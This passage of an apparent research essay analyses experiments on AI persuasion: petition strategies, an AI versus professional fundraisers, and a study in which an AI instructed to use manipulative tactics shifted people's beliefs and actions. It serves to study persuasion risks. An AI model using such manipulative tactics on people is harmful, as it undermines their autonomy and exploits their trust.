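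Sampling error in the effects makes a correlation harder to detect still. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, give a formula for how much noise in one of the two effects shrinks it:

observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + noise variance / true variance)

The published test of whether the eight strategies differed in signing allows a rough estimate of the noise. Its χ² statistic was 22.4, and chance alone would produce about 7, so about 31% of the observed variance between strategies is noise and 69% is real. A true correlation of 0.6 would therefore appear as 0.6 × √0.69, or about 0.50. The 2025 experiment had only about 430 people per condition. If the true signing effects varied as much there, a correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.42, and noise in the attitude effects would reduce it further.

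The small number of strategies is therefore a bigger problem than noise, at least in 2026. Recruiting more people for the same eight strategies would hardly narrow the interval. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024) presents estimators that can recover the relationship between true effects from noisy experiments, but only when there are many experiments.

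The strategies also differed little in how much they increased signing. Their effects on signing ranged from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, while their effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. If every strategy had raised signing equally, the two sets of effects could not have been correlated, however much attitude change had contributed to the signatures.

The correlation between learning and signing has the same weakness, but its contrast with the correlation between learning and attitudes is harder to dismiss, because the intervals for the two do not overlap in the 2025 experiment. Part of the contrast may come from how the team measured learning. People rated their learning after the conversation, on the same kind of agreement scale they used for their attitudes. A strategy that left people feeling agreeable would raise both ratings without necessarily making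 anyone type in an email address.

### Facts against strategies built for action

Facts could encourage signing even though the information prompt ranked last in the 2026 experiment, because the researchers compared it with strategies they had chosen for their ability to turn intentions into action. Suppose that each additional claim raises signing by 0.2 pp and that the information prompt produces 15 more claims than the planning strategy. Those claims would raise signing by 3 pp. If making a concrete plan raises signing by 8 pp, the information prompt would still produce 5 pp less signing than the planning strategy, which is the gap in the experiment.

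This bias affects any comparison of prompts, but here it probably hides an effect of claims instead of exaggerating it. Hackenburg and colleagues also rely on the Science study to show that the prompt greatly increases the number of claims, so the petition results compare instructions and do not estimate the effect of each claim.

The 2025 experiment is better evidence against a large effect of facts, because its random prompts were not chosen as the best at prompting action. Signing was 1 pp lower with the information prompt than with the random prompts, with a margin of error of about 3 pp, given about 2,100 people in each group. The information prompt could therefore have raised signing by up to about 2 pp, or 0.2 pp per claim if it added ten claims per conversation. This figure is not directly comparable to the Science study's 0.30 pp per claim, which refers to a 100-point attitude scale.

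### Supporters and non-supporters

In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI changed attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, and changed behaviour mainly among people who had. They checked whether this was because supporters had no room to move up the attitude scale, and concluded that it was not.

This can produce a misleading comparison between strategies. In the following invented example, half of the participants support the petition at the start.

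| | Facts | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude change, non-supporters (standard deviations) | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Attitude change, supporters | 0 | 0 |
| **Average attitude change** | **0.20** | **0.05** |
| Added signatures, non-supporters (pp) | 10 | 6 |
| Added signatures, supporters (pp) | 22 | 36 |
| **Average added signatures** | **16** | **21** |

On average, facts change attitudes more than planning does, but planning produces more signatures. Among non-supporters, though, facts do better on both measures, and changing their minds may be what leads them to sign. This doesn't show up in the overall comparison because most of the added signatures come from supporters, who only needed a push to act. A correlation across strategies therefore cannot test whether people who change their minds become more likely to sign. Researchers could learn more by comparing strategies separately among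 supporters and non-supporters.

Hackenburg and colleagues relate their result to the distinction between persuasion and mobilisation in politics. This distinction matters to a campaign because a fact-heavy conversation with an AI might be better for winning over opponents, while a conversation about what to do next might work better on sympathisers who have never got round to signing.

### Other studies of belief and behaviour

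*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) also found that belief and behaviour do not always change together. Its nine experiments, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, compared conversations with Google's Gemini 3 Pro to a set of cards that argued for the same side.

On public policy, the AI changed beliefs and increased petition signing more than the cards did, but donations did not differ significantly. On investments, it changed beliefs and made people more willing to stake their bonus, but not more willing to consult a financial adviser. On health supplements, an AI instructed to use manipulative tactics changed more people's preferences than the cards did, but it did not significantly affect either of the two actions.

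The petition result is less informative about mechanism than it looks, because the design ties signing to belief. Participants saw a petition that matched their own final opinion, and a signature counted as a success only if the AI had argued for that side. Someone whom the AI failed to convince therefore could not sign a petition that counted.

Particular tactics have not reliably predicted action either. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the AI's messages contained a manipulative tactic when its instructions asked for them and 8.8% when they did not, but the two versions changed belief and behaviour by similar amounts. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026) used AI models to label the strategies in 1,017 conversations where one person asked another to donate to Save the Children. The kinds of strategy used explained very little about who donated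 (pseudo-R² about 0.015). However, most conversations contained several strategies, so recording only whether each one appeared is a crude measure.

When the persuader tried to induce guilt, 32.7% of people donated, compared with 56.0% otherwise. Akbulut and colleagues likewise found that appeals to guilt or fear were associated with less change in belief and behaviour. Guilt may put people off, but persuaders may also resort to it when someone is already refusing, and neither study can separate these explanations.

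Experiments that assign an AI's manner avoid this problem. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), for example, varied a chatbot's optimism, authority and style of reasoning. Whether the chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic had only a small effect on donations.

### An AI against professional fundraisers

In the fourth study of their contest between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to present facts about what an individual donation to Save the Children achieves. The AI competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, listeners decided how much of a £1 bonus to give away.

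| Comparison | Difference in the share of the bonus donated (pp) |
|---|---|
| AI minus control | 21.3 [16.6, 26.0] |
| Canvassers minus control | 6.6 [1.5, 11.6] |
| AI minus canvassers | 14.7 [11.3, 18.1] |

The AI's 14.7 pp lead over the canvassers came more from larger gifts than from additional donors. The AI raised the share of people who gave anything by 6.0 pp more than the canvassers did, and donors who had talked to it gave 12.9 pp more of their £1 bonus. Even if every additional donor had given the full £1, they would account for only 6 pp of the lead.

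Listeners also rated their partner on seven mechanisms that might lead to a donation, such as stirring emotions, helping them plan, and showing what a gift would achieve. The AI scored higher on all seven, and on each of the 14 questions behind them, so the ratings cannot identify which mechanism led to donations. The AI's instructions mentioned only the impact of donations, yet its lead on that mechanism (10.3 points) was smaller than its lead on planning (15.0) and on building commitment (12.6). Claude may have used those approaches without being told to, or, as Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, people who felt convinced may have rated their partner highly on everything.

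People can distinguish between persuasion strategies to some extent when they give ratings of this kind. In the 2026 petition experiment, each strategy generally scored highest on the mechanism it was meant to activate. But all the persuaders in that experiment were AIs. When one persuader is an AI and the other is a human, differences in fluency, speed and argument strength can raise every rating together.

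About four and a half months later, the team gave listeners a new £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this choice, and their effects differed by 1.4 pp [−2.2, 5.0]. The AI had raised donations earlier, but it did not leave most people with a lasting inclination to give more.

### Issue facts and impact facts

The petition and donation results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments made different comparisons. The petition experiment compared strategies used by an AI, and a factual approach came last. The donation experiment compared human canvassers with an AI that used only impact facts, and the AI led by 14.7 pp. That lead doesn't show whether impact facts work better than, worse than or as well as other strategies an AI could use.

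The petition experiment gives only weak evidence that facts about impact work better than facts about an issue. The impact strategy raised signing by between 16.2 and 20.6 pp, so it beat issue facts by at most 4.4 pp, which is about the margin of error with 1,000 people per strategy. A difference is still plausible, because someone who already cares about child poverty would learn little from another statistic about it but might act on learning what a small gift pays for.

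Impact facts may be more useful for donations than for petitions, because donors also decide how much to give. Learning what each additional penny achieves could persuade someone who was already going to donate 30p to donate 60p. The large difference in gift size fits this idea, but a more engaging or fluent fundraiser might have had the same effect. Comparing the AI's 21.3 pp with the 4.9 pp of the 2025 petition experiment does not isolate the role of impact facts either, because the AI in that experiment was asking for signatures, any donation was a side effect, and the charities and bonuses were different.

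An AI can also raise more money than human writers without supplying more information. In two experiments with about 650 Americans each, Caffier and colleagues limited both GPT-4.5 and human writers to social media posts of 280 characters. Readers gave more to the charities in the AI's posts, although the differences were small and each reader had only 10 cents to share out. The human writers were students of behavioural science in one experiment and paid lay people in the other, so professional fundraisers might have done better. Because the limit kept either side from winning by writing more, some of an AI's advantage in fundraising may come from how it words an appeal.

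Researchers could test whether the kind of information matters by having the same AI raise money for the same charity with issue facts, impact facts, or an appeal of equal length that contains neither. They would need to measure attitudes as well as donations and recruit enough people who do not already support the cause. If impact facts increased donations without changing opinions of the charity, that would be evidence that attitudes and actions have different mechanisms, and it would be much stronger evidence than a correlation across eight strategies.
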